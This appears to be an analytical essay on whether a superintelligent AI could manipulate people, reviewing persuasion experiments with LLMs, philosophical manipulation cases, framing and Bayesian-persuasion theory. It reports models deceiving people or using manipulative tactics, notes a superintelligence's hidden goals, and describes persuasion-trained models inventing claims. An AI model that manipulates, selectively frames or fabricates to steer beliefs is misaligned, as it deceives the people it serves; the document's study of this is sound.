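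Conversation with an AI may persuade people more than facts alone. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited 789 Americans with conspiratorial views about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, days after it happened. Those who discussed it with an AI ended up with conspiracy beliefs 0.38 standard deviations weaker than those of a comparison group (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically differ). Some of the comparison group had read a fact sheet, but others had chatted about something irrelevant, so it is uncertain whether conversation works better than facts alone.

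In all of these experiments, the AI argued against conspiracy theories, most of which are false. The experiments don't show whether it could argue as persuasively for those theories.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told an AI to argue for or against it and allowed it to lie. A fact-check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against it. Ordinary GPT-4o did about the same. In both experiments, people rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it was promoting the conspiracy.

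Truth did have some advantages. Arguing against the conspiracy theory shifted belief by 40 points or more in 16% of people, compared with 7% for arguing in favor. A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it lowered belief by 11 points when assigned to argue against the theory but raised it by only 4.6 when assigned to argue for it. Part of that gap came from conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory at all, and often argued against it.

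Training also made a large difference. When the models were told to promote the conspiracy, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in it by 23 points, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points.

These results suggest that people respond to what looks like evidence and can't check it during a conversation. An AI can mislead people by giving them false premises to reason from, without bypassing their reasoning. The 4.6-point rise under the accuracy rule also suggests that mostly true statements can mislead people.

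### Pressure, tricks and hidden persuasion

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested directly for manipulation in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which secretly promoted one option. The researchers told some versions of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. They gave other versions the same secret goal without those instructions and told them not to deceive. A comparison group instead flipped over cards that also favored one side.

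In the policy conversations, the model used at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when not. Yet the instructed version was no better at changing people's minds about policy than the uninstructed one, though both were more effective than the cards.

Results on the other topics were mixed. On investments, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, and the manipulative version was better at strengthening existing preferences. On health, the manipulative version got more people to switch supplements than the cards or the other version did, while the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. Results also differed between countries, most noticeably in India.

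This is only weak evidence that crude manipulation makes ordinary argument much more persuasive, at least for politics. The less manipulative version also had a hidden goal and sometimes used the same tactics, so the result doesn't show that it was free of manipulation. The study also didn't test subtle tactics, which a superintelligence would presumably prefer.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion in everyday use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income (regular payments from the government to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other groups used an ordinary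 chatbot, and at the end one of these groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the proposal had been on a ballot, the hidden argument would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have changed it by about 21 points.

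Hidden persuasion had few chances to work. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. When it did come up, the chatbot typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did encounter the arguments was still only 0.068. People in the group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it.

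The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while people had days or weeks to forget what the hidden persuader told them. Still, the chatbot in the open conversation persuaded people even though they could easily tell it was trying to, so the power of today's systems doesn't seem to depend on hiding what they are doing.

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that people who had reason to see a model as politically biased rated it as less persuasive and trusted chatbots less afterwards.

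### Predicting what someone will believe

The argument depends on predicting changes in belief as well as causing them, and today's systems are less impressive at prediction. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as loneliness or investing. In some conversations GPT-4o secretly pushed them toward a harmful goal, such as depending on the AI, and in others toward a beneficial one. Some versions had personal information about the user. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

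The researchers then asked language models to predict how far each person's belief had moved. The predictions correlated with the real changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, which means they accounted for roughly a tenth to a quarter of the variation between people. Some models consistently overestimated the changes and others underestimated them. Scores from existing tools for spotting manipulative language had no relation to how much people's beliefs changed.

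A forecaster who knew only that trusting people change their minds more easily could get some of these cases right without knowing which answer would persuade a particular person. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while their politics, age and religion made no reliable difference. Step 1 needs a harder kind of prediction, because the superintelligence has to compare how answers it hasn't given yet would affect a particular person.

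Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues built a crude system for choosing persuasive replies. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how a reply would affect someone's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point shift in opinion that open models achieved without it, but only 0.6 points to the 9.8-point shift that commercial models achieved. The researchers suggest that commercial models write drafts too similar to leave much choice, and that choosing among more varied drafts would probably work better.

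So step 1 isn't true of these systems. They can tell to some extent who will change their mind, and choosing among replies helps a little. A superintelligence would surely do better, but it probably couldn't predict perfectly. People often rate the same statement differently on different days for no particular reason, and even a superintelligence couldn't predict all of that variation from a conversation.

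### Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organization Forethought, argues for expecting greater persuasive ability from AI. Linch places the AI systems of mid-2026 between professionals and the best humans at persuasion in laboratory settings, but only between average people and professionals in the real world. Linch uses "superhuman" to describe, for example, an AI that is substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, not one capable of hypnosis or irresistible arguments.

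Persuasion in that sense includes much that these experiments haven't tested. An AI could build a relationship over years, or talk to everyone in an organization at once. It could also change what people think others will do, for example by convincing each general that all the others support a coup. Linch thinks AI is reasonably likely to exceed the best humans at such things soon, though perhaps not before it has automated AI research.

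Newer models also seem to be more persuasive. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in conspiracy theories about twice as much as GPT-4o did, although the two models talked to different groups of people. If current models only match expert debaters at equal length, they could presumably improve what they say as well as how much they say.

The case for a limit on AI persuasion starts from human psychology. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues point to influential theories that put hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded. The psychologist Kerem Oktar, in an interview with *Nautilus*, argues that some beliefs tie people to their family, religion or political group. Giving up such a belief puts those ties at risk, so information alone is unlikely to shift it much.

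The experiments also show diminishing returns. Persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 10 claims to 20 helps about as much as going from 20 to 40, and people can only read so much. Model size follows a similar pattern. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that using ten times more computing power in training adds about 1.6 points. On that trend, a million times more would add less than 10 points.

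Persuasion also requires people's attention. Few people spend fifteen minutes debating policy with a chatbot unless someone pays them, and the experiment on basic income suggests that slipping the subject into other conversations is a poor substitute. Linch adds that industries built on persuasion have adopted AI much more slowly than software engineering has, which would be odd if AI were already as persuasive as their professionals.

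These are good reasons to doubt that a slightly better chatbot could persuade people to abandon their political views, but they are weaker evidence about a superintelligence. The trend with model size was measured in short text conversations with models available by May 2025, and two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. We can't use that trend to predict what would happen if a system discovered a better method of persuasion.

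The limits also apply mainly to beliefs that people already hold and want to keep. But the argument starts with someone asking a superintelligence a question, often because they don't know the answer. A person who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together has no political identity at stake and will probably believe the answer. So even without superhuman powers of persuasion, a superintelligence could have a great deal of influence over people who came to it for answers.

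A limit on persuasion would therefore weaken step 5 more than step 1. Step 5 says that the superintelligence settles what people believe. If nothing it said could change a man's religion, it wouldn't settle his religion, but it could still predict that he would keep it.

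## Does knowing how someone will respond make speaking to them a form of control?

Predicting a belief is harder to distinguish from determining it when the superintelligence is also the speaker, because it chooses its words knowing what effect they will have. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes argues that our ordinary idea of manipulation no longer holds when the speaker has that kind of knowledge.

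### Tracing an action back to a will

Suppose Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. Most people would trace the cause past Ahmed to Bob, who wanted the button pressed and used Ahmed to do it. If Ahmed had known what the button did and wanted to press it, they would have stopped at Ahmed. According to Byrnes, people count an action as manipulated when they trace its cause to someone else's will. They assign blame in the same way, so someone who tricks another person into robbing a bank is at least partly responsible for the robbery.

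The search for a cause can only stop at Ahmed's will if nothing lies behind it. Byrnes thinks people do picture the will this way, because we tend to treat our own reactions as properties of things, as when we say that birthdays are exciting. Other people keep surprising us, so we see them as unpredictable by nature, when we just don't know how they work. Still, we can often tell what they are after. Someone watching a friend drink coffee can't foresee exactly how her hand will move, but expects the coffee to reach her mouth. They explain this by saying that she wants the coffee, and the wanting seems to start with her.

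But wants have causes. An empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, which makes people hungry, and someone who learns this may feel slightly controlled by it. Byrnes thinks that the better a cause predicts a choice, the less free the choice seems. A mind that could predict people almost perfectly would always see causes beyond a person's will, such as their biology, their upbringing and whatever somebody said to them that morning. It might see people much as we see a pile of rocks we are trying to balance. We can avoid thinking about where the rocks will end up, but it makes no sense to talk about letting them decide.

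Byrnes concludes that the idea of manipulation may not restrain an AI that models people well. The idea depends on intuitions about free will, and an AI that planned with an accurate model of people would not use those intuitions. It might still have them, just as the moon still seems to follow NASA's engineers when they walk at night. But the engineers can plan lunar trajectories despite this illusion because they never use it in their calculations, so the comparison doesn't show that the intuitions would restrain the AI.

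Another discouraging precedent is that people who become good at influencing others mostly make full use of the skill and call it "counsel" or "inspiration" rather than "manipulation". Byrnes ties this habit to the same picture of the will, in which we treat a desire as our own if we are glad to have it and as an intrusion if we aren't. He imagines an AI that wants to make paperclips but also wants to follow social norms and not manipulate anyone. It might gradually talk people into norms that favor paperclips, while telling itself it was giving helpful counsel.

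Byrnes claims both that the ordinary concept of manipulation is confused and that it won't restrain an AI that understands people. His evidence that people picture the will as uncaused is mostly introspective, and he grants that the picture is somewhat specific to mainstream Western culture. One commenter replied that we can describe manipulation without mentioning free will. In the commenter's description, one person says something false or incomplete that predictably gives another person false beliefs, and the second person acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the first. Byrnes answered that the free-will picture still affects how people use the word, and that he mainly wanted readers to take seriously the possibility that manipulation has no rigorous definition.

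That is a more modest claim, and the commenter seems right about Bob. His lie would still fit the description even if we knew the causes of every event in both men's brains. Byrnes himself mentions temperature, a concept physicists use because they can't follow every particle. Someone who could follow every particle wouldn't need the word, but hot tea would still burn their tongue.

### Diana and Professor Plum

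Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people could be free and morally responsible in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Compatibilists think they could, and incompatibilists think they couldn't. One of the main incompatibilist arguments involves manipulators who know exactly how their victims will respond, and these manipulators are a useful comparison for a superintelligence.

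In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* discusses, a goddess named Diana lives in a deterministic world and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the state of the entire universe, and works out from them that a zygote (a fertilized egg) with one precise makeup, placed in a woman named Mary, will grow into a man who brings the event about. She creates the zygote. Thirty years later the man, Ernie, who is rational and self-controlled, thinks carefully and does what Diana planned.

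Many people feel that Ernie didn't act freely. But Ernie has an atom-for-atom duplicate, Bert, who came about in the ordinary way. Bert faces the same circumstances, and he reasons and acts as Ernie does. If there is no relevant difference between them, Bert isn't free either, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world.

Derk Pereboom's argument has four cases, and in each one Professor Plum kills someone called White for selfish reasons. *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* gives a detailed version of the first. Just before Plum starts thinking about whether to kill White, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing that this will lead him to kill. Plum still deliberates, and he has no irresistible urge.

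De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024), summarize the rest of Pereboom's four-case argument. In the second case, the manipulators program Plum in advance to behave as they intend. In the third, he picks up the same selfishness from the society he grows up in. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks Plum isn't responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to make him responsible.

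The philosopher Eddy Nahmias suggested that people might excuse Plum in the first case but not the last because they assume the neuroscientists would have pushed harder if Plum had been kinder. So Pereboom adds that it takes 15 "egoistic strength units" to make Plum kill White, the most the equipment can produce. If Plum had just heard that a good journal had accepted his paper, it would have taken 16, and he would have spared White. Pereboom still thinks Plum isn't responsible, because the neuroscientists correctly calculated that 15 would be enough that day. In effect, Nahmias and Pereboom disagree about whether manipulators who know what their push will do must also be able to adjust it to relieve Plum of responsibility.

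Some compatibilists accept that the victims are responsible. Harry Frankfurt holds that freedom depends on what is going on in a person's mind when they act, not on how it got there. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, John Martin Fischer imagines human parents who conceive Ernie with specific intentions about what he will do thirty years later. Fischer finds these plans irrelevant to Ernie's responsibility as an adult.

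Others reverse the arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why, if there is no relevant difference between Ernie and Bert, we shouldn't reason from Bert's freedom to Ernie's. We have ordinary grounds for thinking that Bert acts freely, but only an intuition about a story involving a goddess for thinking that Ernie doesn't. Michael McKenna similarly starts from Plum's fourth case, where an open-minded person would have no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible, and carries that uncertainty back to the first.

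These replies seem strong to me, at least against someone who relies on the feeling that Ernie is unfree. But the strong claim wouldn't follow even if Pereboom were right. He concludes that nobody deserves blame or praise just for what they have done. According to Gregg Caruso's *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, Pereboom also thinks that people can deliberate rationally while believing that earlier causes determine their actions. So people without free will in his sense could still weigh evidence, and others could still lie to them. Besides, if ordinary causes threaten freedom as much as manipulators do, a schoolteacher's lesson has the same defect as a superintelligence's.

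### Designing a person and talking to one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "global manipulation" for programming or reprogramming most of someone's mind, as in these thought experiments. It notes that few philosophers have explored how global manipulation relates to ordinary manipulation, such as nagging and guilt trips.

One difference is how much of the person exists before the manipulator starts. Diana plans everything about Ernie, including the values and abilities he will use to judge what to do. When Irving tries to make Tonya feel guilty, she already has beliefs, values and friends, and she can draw on them to judge what he says. A superintelligence answering an adult's question is in Irving's position. It would be closer to Diana's if it brought up a child. C. S. Lewis feared this kind of power in people able to shape later generations.

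Other people's arguments and sales pitches often change our minds, and we don't usually think this takes away our free will. We think we could have resisted, and may blame ourselves for not doing so. This is less reassuring if the other party is a superintelligence, because perhaps we couldn't have resisted.

The free-will literature also asks whether the victim is responsible, which is a different question. In another of Mele's cases, psychologists replace a gentle woman's values with a murderer's while she sleeps. She wakes up, thinks it over and kills her neighbor. Many people think she isn't responsible. But they tend to say the same if an electromagnetic storm changed her values, and nobody would call that manipulation. So the fact that someone isn't responsible for what they did doesn't show that they were manipulated.

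Some philosophers think what matters is being subject to another person's will, which is close to the intuition Byrnes describes. Robyn Repko Waller argues that people deserve less blame or praise for an action if someone else intended it and intervened to bring it about. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, object that this condition covers far too many cases. If Carl is cranky and eats a candy bar because a friend suggested it, the friend intended the action and brought it about. Under Waller's condition, the friend differs from Diana only in that Diana planned more of Ernie's life.

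Control doesn't require perfect prediction. De Marco and Cyr imagine an incompetent neurosurgeon who tries to turn a kind woman into a killer and succeeds by luck. Most of his later patients die or develop odd obsessions, such as petting penguins. The woman seems no more responsible for killing than if an expert had operated on her.

One can also predict someone reliably without controlling them. In a thought experiment by Frankfurt, a neuroscientist secretly monitors a man's brain, ready to step in if he is about to make the wrong choice. The man makes the right one by himself, and the neuroscientist does nothing. Many philosophers think the man is responsible, because he would have deliberated in the same way if nobody had been watching. Prediction and control are clearly separate here only because the neuroscientist never acts, whereas a superintelligence does act when it answers a question.

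### The teacher and the proof

Suppose a teacher shows a pupil the proof that there is no largest prime number. She has taught him for years and knows that he will accept it. She intends him to believe the conclusion, and he believes it because of what she does. Diana likewise intends, foresees and causes what Ernie does, yet it would be strange to say that the teacher controls what her pupil believes.

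Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias's account of causation helps explain the difference. They define the causal source of an event as the earlier cause with the strongest connection to it. A connection is stronger if it predicts the effect across a wider range of changes to both the cause and the surrounding conditions.

By this standard, Diana is the source of what Ernie does. If she had wanted him to do something else, she would have made a different zygote, and he would have done that instead. Ernie's own decision predicts his action less well. Suppose that just after he decided, his sister texted him that she had landed on Mars. He might be so proud that he forgot his plan and walked away. But Diana would have foreseen the text and allowed for it.

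If the teacher had wanted her pupil to believe that there is a largest prime, she could have written a bad proof. But a pupil who can follow the good proof would have a decent chance of spotting the mistake, and knowing him well wouldn't help her much. His belief depends much more on whether the proof is sound than on what she wants. She can predict that he will accept the good proof because she knows that it is sound and that he can follow it.

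A pupil who is good at mathematics gives predictable answers because of his skill, which is a problem for the idea that better prediction leaves less room for a person's own judgment. A pupil who guessed at random would be harder to predict, but nobody would say his judgment was more his own. Compatibilists similarly hold that we choose freely when our choices depend on our deliberation and reasons, so that different reasons would have led us to choose differently. That can be true even if all our choices have causes.

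De Marco and Cyr doubt that Deery and Nahmias have explained why manipulated people aren't responsible. A neurosurgeon who manipulates someone into killing, but succeeds only by luck, isn't the causal source of the killing, since he would have failed if things had gone slightly differently. Yet the person he manipulated still seems blameless. This is a good objection to Deery and Nahmias's account as a theory of responsibility, but it matters less here, because the question is what a speaker controls when they know what will happen.

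### Would they have believed it if it were false?

The teacher example suggests a test. Would the listener have been brought to the same belief if it were false?

The test needs adjusting for mathematics, because the claim that there is no largest prime couldn't have been false. We can instead ask whether a flawed proof would have convinced the pupil just as easily. The test is simpler for ordinary facts. Suppose someone asks a superintelligence whether two medicines are safe to take together, and believes it when it says they are. If it would have warned the person had the combination been dangerous, and the person would have believed the warning, the belief depends on the facts. If it would have called the medicines safe anyway, perhaps because it wanted to please, the belief depends on what the superintelligence wanted. Bob's lie fails the test because he would have told Ahmed the same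 story whatever the button did.

The test doesn't assume that anyone has an uncaused will. A mind that understood all the causes of a person's beliefs could still apply it, and would probably apply it better than we can. So Byrnes seems to be wrong if he thinks no useful distinction would be left once we understood people completely. But his worry about restraint remains, because an AI that wants paperclips could know it was failing the test and not care. He is concerned with what people want as well as what they believe, and it is unclear what it would mean for a desire to be false.

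Someone can fail the test without manipulating anyone. If a laboratory misses a patient's illness, his doctor might tell him that he is healthy. The patient then believes something false, and the doctor would have said the same thing if it had been true, but the doctor has only passed on the laboratory's mistake. Wei Dai's honest AI with a biased understanding of moral philosophy could fail the same way.

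Costello, Pelrine and colleagues came close to running this test when they had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories. Their results suggest that people's beliefs depended on the facts much more when a rule kept the AI accurate than when it was free to lie.

An AI that can convince anyone of anything, as Armstrong imagined, poses a more serious problem. Suppose it chooses to argue only for what is true. It tells someone that the two medicines are safe together, and they are. If they had been dangerous together, it would have argued that instead, and the person would have believed it. So the AI passes the test. But the person believes the truth only because the AI chose to argue for it. If it argued tomorrow for something false, they would believe that too, much as Ernie would have done whatever Diana wanted.

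We can see the difference by keeping the facts the same and changing what the speaker wants the listener to believe. The teacher couldn't reliably have convinced her pupil that there is a largest prime, but the AI could have convinced the person that the medicines were dangerous. Knowing how someone will respond therefore isn't enough to establish step 5 of the argument, that the superintelligence settles what the listener believes. Step 5 also requires that the listener would have believed the superintelligence whichever claim it made.

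Being able to mislead someone isn't the same as misleading them. Most patients would believe a doctor who lied about a scan, but that doesn't make an honest doctor a manipulator. Similarly, the neuroscientist in Frankfurt's thought experiment could have forced a man's choice but didn't.

It may therefore matter how the AI convinced the person on this occasion. If it gave them evidence they could assess, and would have needed tricks to convince them of the opposite, then the unused tricks are like the neuroscientist who never stepped in. But if the same methods would have worked equally well for either conclusion, then the evidence wasn't what convinced them, and they ended up with a true belief only because the AI chose to give them one. The person might not be able to tell which had happened, since both conversations could feel like being shown good reasons.

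## Can true statements manipulate through selection and framing?

A superintelligence that never said anything false would still have to choose which true things to say and how to put them. According to step 3 of the argument, none of those choices is neutral. They include selective disclosure, which means stating some true facts and leaving out others, and framing, which is the wording, order and emphasis used to present the same facts.

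### Some frame is unavoidable

Defenders of nudges excuse deliberate framing because some framing is unavoidable, just as a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that some bumping on the subway is unavoidable too, but that doesn't excuse Jones for deliberately shoving his rival off. This objection seems even stronger against a superintelligence. Jones can honestly say that most of his bumps were accidents, but a mind that foresees the effect of every wording can't say that about any of its choices. Still, a passenger who squeezes toward the exit also knows he will bump the woman next to him, and he isn't shoving her. Jones's shove is wrong because he uses it to get something at his rival's expense. Similarly, a doctor may know that survival rates reassure people and mention them first because she does so with every patient, not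 to get a particular answer.

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a doctor who frames a true statistic to get the decision he wants from his patient. Dr. Rasmussin's patient, Ms. Jackson, is ninety and has at most six months to live. She wants an expensive treatment for a condition that isn't life-threatening. He has already decided not to provide it, because other patients would benefit more, but he doesn't want to hurt her by saying so. So he tells her that 10% of patients don't survive the treatment, and she turns it down. If he had told her that 90% survive, she would have kept insisting.

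Gorin seems right that Dr. Rasmussin manipulated his patient, even though everything he told her was true. The case doesn't quite test framing alone, because he also hid the fact that the treatment wasn't available. But even if he would have provided it had she asked again, he would still have used the wording to get an answer that her own values didn't support. Gorin thinks a doctor also manipulates a severely depressed patient by using a frame to help her choose what she really values, but he doesn't consider this wrong.

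### Twenty small choices

A single frame rarely determines what someone believes, but a long explanation contains many, and a superintelligence could choose them all to favor the same conclusion. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how their effects could accumulate.

Suppose an explanation involves twenty choices between two ways of presenting something, such as which of two facts comes first, and each choice shifts the listener's log-odds of a claim up or down by 0.1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. I use log-odds because separate shifts add.

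A listener who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1 and log-odds of 0. One choice in favor of the claim raises the log-odds to 0.1, or about 52.5%, a change the listener would hardly notice. Twenty such choices raise the log-odds to 2, or odds of about 7.4 to 1, which is 88%. If all twenty go the other way, the listener ends up at 12% on the same facts.

Real framing effects probably don't add up this neatly. People may stop responding to a technique they have seen several times, and in the persuasion experiments, tailoring messages to each person helped only slightly. But the total effect in the calculation doesn't depend on any single choice being powerful, so a list of forbidden tricks wouldn't catch what the speaker is doing.

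One remedy is to toss a coin for each choice, so that the pushes mostly cancel out. About three quarters of listeners would end up between 40% and 60%, and only about one in a million would reach 88%. This would prevent steering, but people would still change their minds for reasons unrelated to the facts, and Armstrong was willing to call even that aimless influence manipulation. It would also make explanations worse, because some choices, such as defining a word before using it, help people understand.

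The speaker could instead give both frames, as in "90% survive and 10% die." One figure still has to come first, but order probably matters less than hearing only one figure. If order mattered a fifth as much, twenty choices would take the listener to 60% instead of 88%. Giving both frames works well for percentages, but less well for examples and comparisons, which often have no natural opposite.

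Armstrong's valet lets the billionaire choose by asking what he wants to base his decision on. This helps when people know what they are choosing between. Ms. Jackson could have asked for survival rates, but she didn't know that the choice would change her answer. If someone had explained this, she would have seen that the two figures mean the same thing and wouldn't have needed to choose.

A better check may be to reverse the frame afterwards. If Ms. Jackson says no to a 10% death rate and yes to a 90% survival rate, she and her doctor learn that she hasn't made up her mind. A superintelligence could often predict the result of this check before speaking, using the same ability to predict people that creates the problem. If it expects a person to reach the same conclusion under either frame, its choice of frame makes no difference to what they believe. If it expects their answer to change,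 it can warn them.

### The prosecutor and the perfect judge

Framing works because people respond differently to the same information when it is worded differently. A perfect reasoner wouldn't, but Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that a speaker who tells only the truth can still influence her by controlling what evidence she sees.

A prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible, whether or not they are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and cares equally about both. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate: whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses. By law, he must then report the full result, whatever it is. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why, and she updates her beliefs perfectly.

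Without any evidence, the judge would acquit everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. If an investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict the 30 defendants out of 100 who are guilty. The prosecutor's best plan is a vaguer investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40.

When the result points to guilt, the judge reasons that 60 defendants out of 100 get this result and half of them are guilty, so her belief in guilt rises from 30% to 50%. She is now indifferent between the two verdicts and, by assumption, convicts. (The prosecutor could clear one or two more innocent people to take her just past 50%.) She therefore convicts all 60, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

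| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Always reveals the truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best design | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The investigation gives the judge real information, but the last column shows that she gets no more verdicts right than if she had acquitted everyone.

The prosecutor's power has a limit. The judge is 50% sure of guilt in 60 cases and certain of innocence in 40, so her average belief in guilt is still 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no investigation can change this average, and that this is the only limit on the beliefs an investigation can produce in a perfect reasoner. The limit doesn't protect listeners like the one in the calculation with twenty frames, because a speaker could bring all of them to 88% whatever the facts were. A higher standard of proof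 also helps. If the judge convicted only when she was 90% sure, the prosecutor could get about 33 convictions instead of 60.

Most accounts of manipulation give little reason to call him manipulative. The judge knows how his influence works, so it isn't hidden. She ends up with no false belief, bad reason or unsuitable emotion, and she is under no pressure. The political theorist Robert Goodin proposed in 1980 that an influence is manipulative if it deceives someone and goes against that person's presumed will. The judge would presumably prefer a better investigation, but nobody has deceived her.

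The accounts on which the prosecutor manipulates her depend on his conduct rather than on what happens in her mind. He fails to track reasons in Gorin's sense, since he designed the investigation to produce convictions whether or not the defendants were guilty. He also seems to manipulate her on Klenk's account, because he doesn't care whether the evidence shows her what she has reason to do. Renzo's account is harder to apply, because she responds perfectly to the reasons she has, but he has kept her from getting better ones.

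It may also matter that he is a prosecutor, because judges expect prosecutors to be partisan and can allow for it. If the judge's own clerk had designed the same investigation for the same purpose, it would look like a betrayal, even though the numbers would be identical. Someone who asks an AI for advice probably expects the loyalty that a judge expects from a clerk.

The result also depends on the prosecutor having to report honestly. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) points out that if he could say whatever he liked, the judge would ignore him and always acquit. A perfectly rational listener would likewise ignore a superintelligence that she knew to be partisan and couldn't check, which would keep her safe from it but also prevent her from learning anything it knows.

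An AI rewarded for persuading people may not stick to the truth anyway. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small language models play the prosecutor in trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each model had a fixed list of evidence, and another language model played the juror. The researchers trained the prosecutors almost entirely on how much they raised the juror's belief in guilt.

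The smaller of the two main models raised the belief of a juror who began at 10% by 49 points before training and by 86 afterwards. Its made-up claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Logical argument was also associated with larger changes in belief, but the training rewarded persuasion by either means. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasiveness and honesty by telling the models which tactics were acceptable and penalizing the others. The juror was a language model, not a human, so the experiment mainly shows what this kind of training encourages. It suggests that an AI won't stick to selecting true facts unless its training includes an incentive to do so.

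### When silence gives the speaker away

Under some conditions, a speaker who is free to withhold facts will reveal all of them. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proved this for a salesman who can conceal what he knows about his product but can't lie about it. The economist Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument in 1980.

*Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains this reasoning using companies, starting with whoever has the best news. Suppose five people are selling cars worth £1,000, £2,000, £3,000, £4,000 and £5,000. Each can prove what their car is worth or say nothing, and buyers offer silent sellers the average value of the silent sellers' cars. If everyone is silent, that average is £3,000, so the owners of the two best cars speak up. The average for the other three is then £2,000, so the owner of the £3,000 car speaks up. The average falls to £1,500,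 so the owner of the £2,000 car speaks up too. Only the owner of the worst car has nothing to gain by speaking, and by then buyers know that car is worth £1,000.

Suppose a superintelligence wants a woman to take a drug and can't lie to her about it. She knows that it knows what the drug does to the liver. If it tells her about the heart and the kidneys but not the liver, she should assume the worst about the liver. It therefore does better to tell her, unless the truth is the worst, in which case she will work that out from its silence. This is a serious problem for the strong claim, because a speaker who is smarter and knows far more than the listener, wants to mislead her and chooses every word can still gain nothing by leaving facts out.

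The conditions are hard to meet, though. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding information, as if the buyer could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

The buyer also has to be able to take in everything there is to report. Milgrom finds that if the buyer can absorb only some of the facts, the salesman may report only the most favorable ones. The buyer isn't fooled, because he assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst thing he heard, but he learns less than he would from full disclosure. For example, the best ten of a seller's ten thousand customer reviews will probably be glowing whatever the product is like. A superintelligence would know far more about most subjects than anyone has time to hear, so this version of the model is closer to its situation.

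People also don't reason as thoroughly as the theory requires. *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2025) notes that many experiments have found incomplete disclosure, and that researchers have suggested senders don't think enough steps ahead. The owner of the £2,000 car, for instance, has to realize that the owners of all three better cars will speak up. A superintelligence would have no difficulty with that, so the remaining weakness would be a listener who didn't become suspicious when it said nothing.

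### Facts the listener can't imagine

The woman who asks about the drug can interpret the AI's silence about her liver because she knows she has one. If the drug's main danger involves a process that no human has discovered, she won't notice that the AI hasn't mentioned it. Even if she is very suspicious of the AI, she can't draw conclusions from the absence of something she has never thought of.

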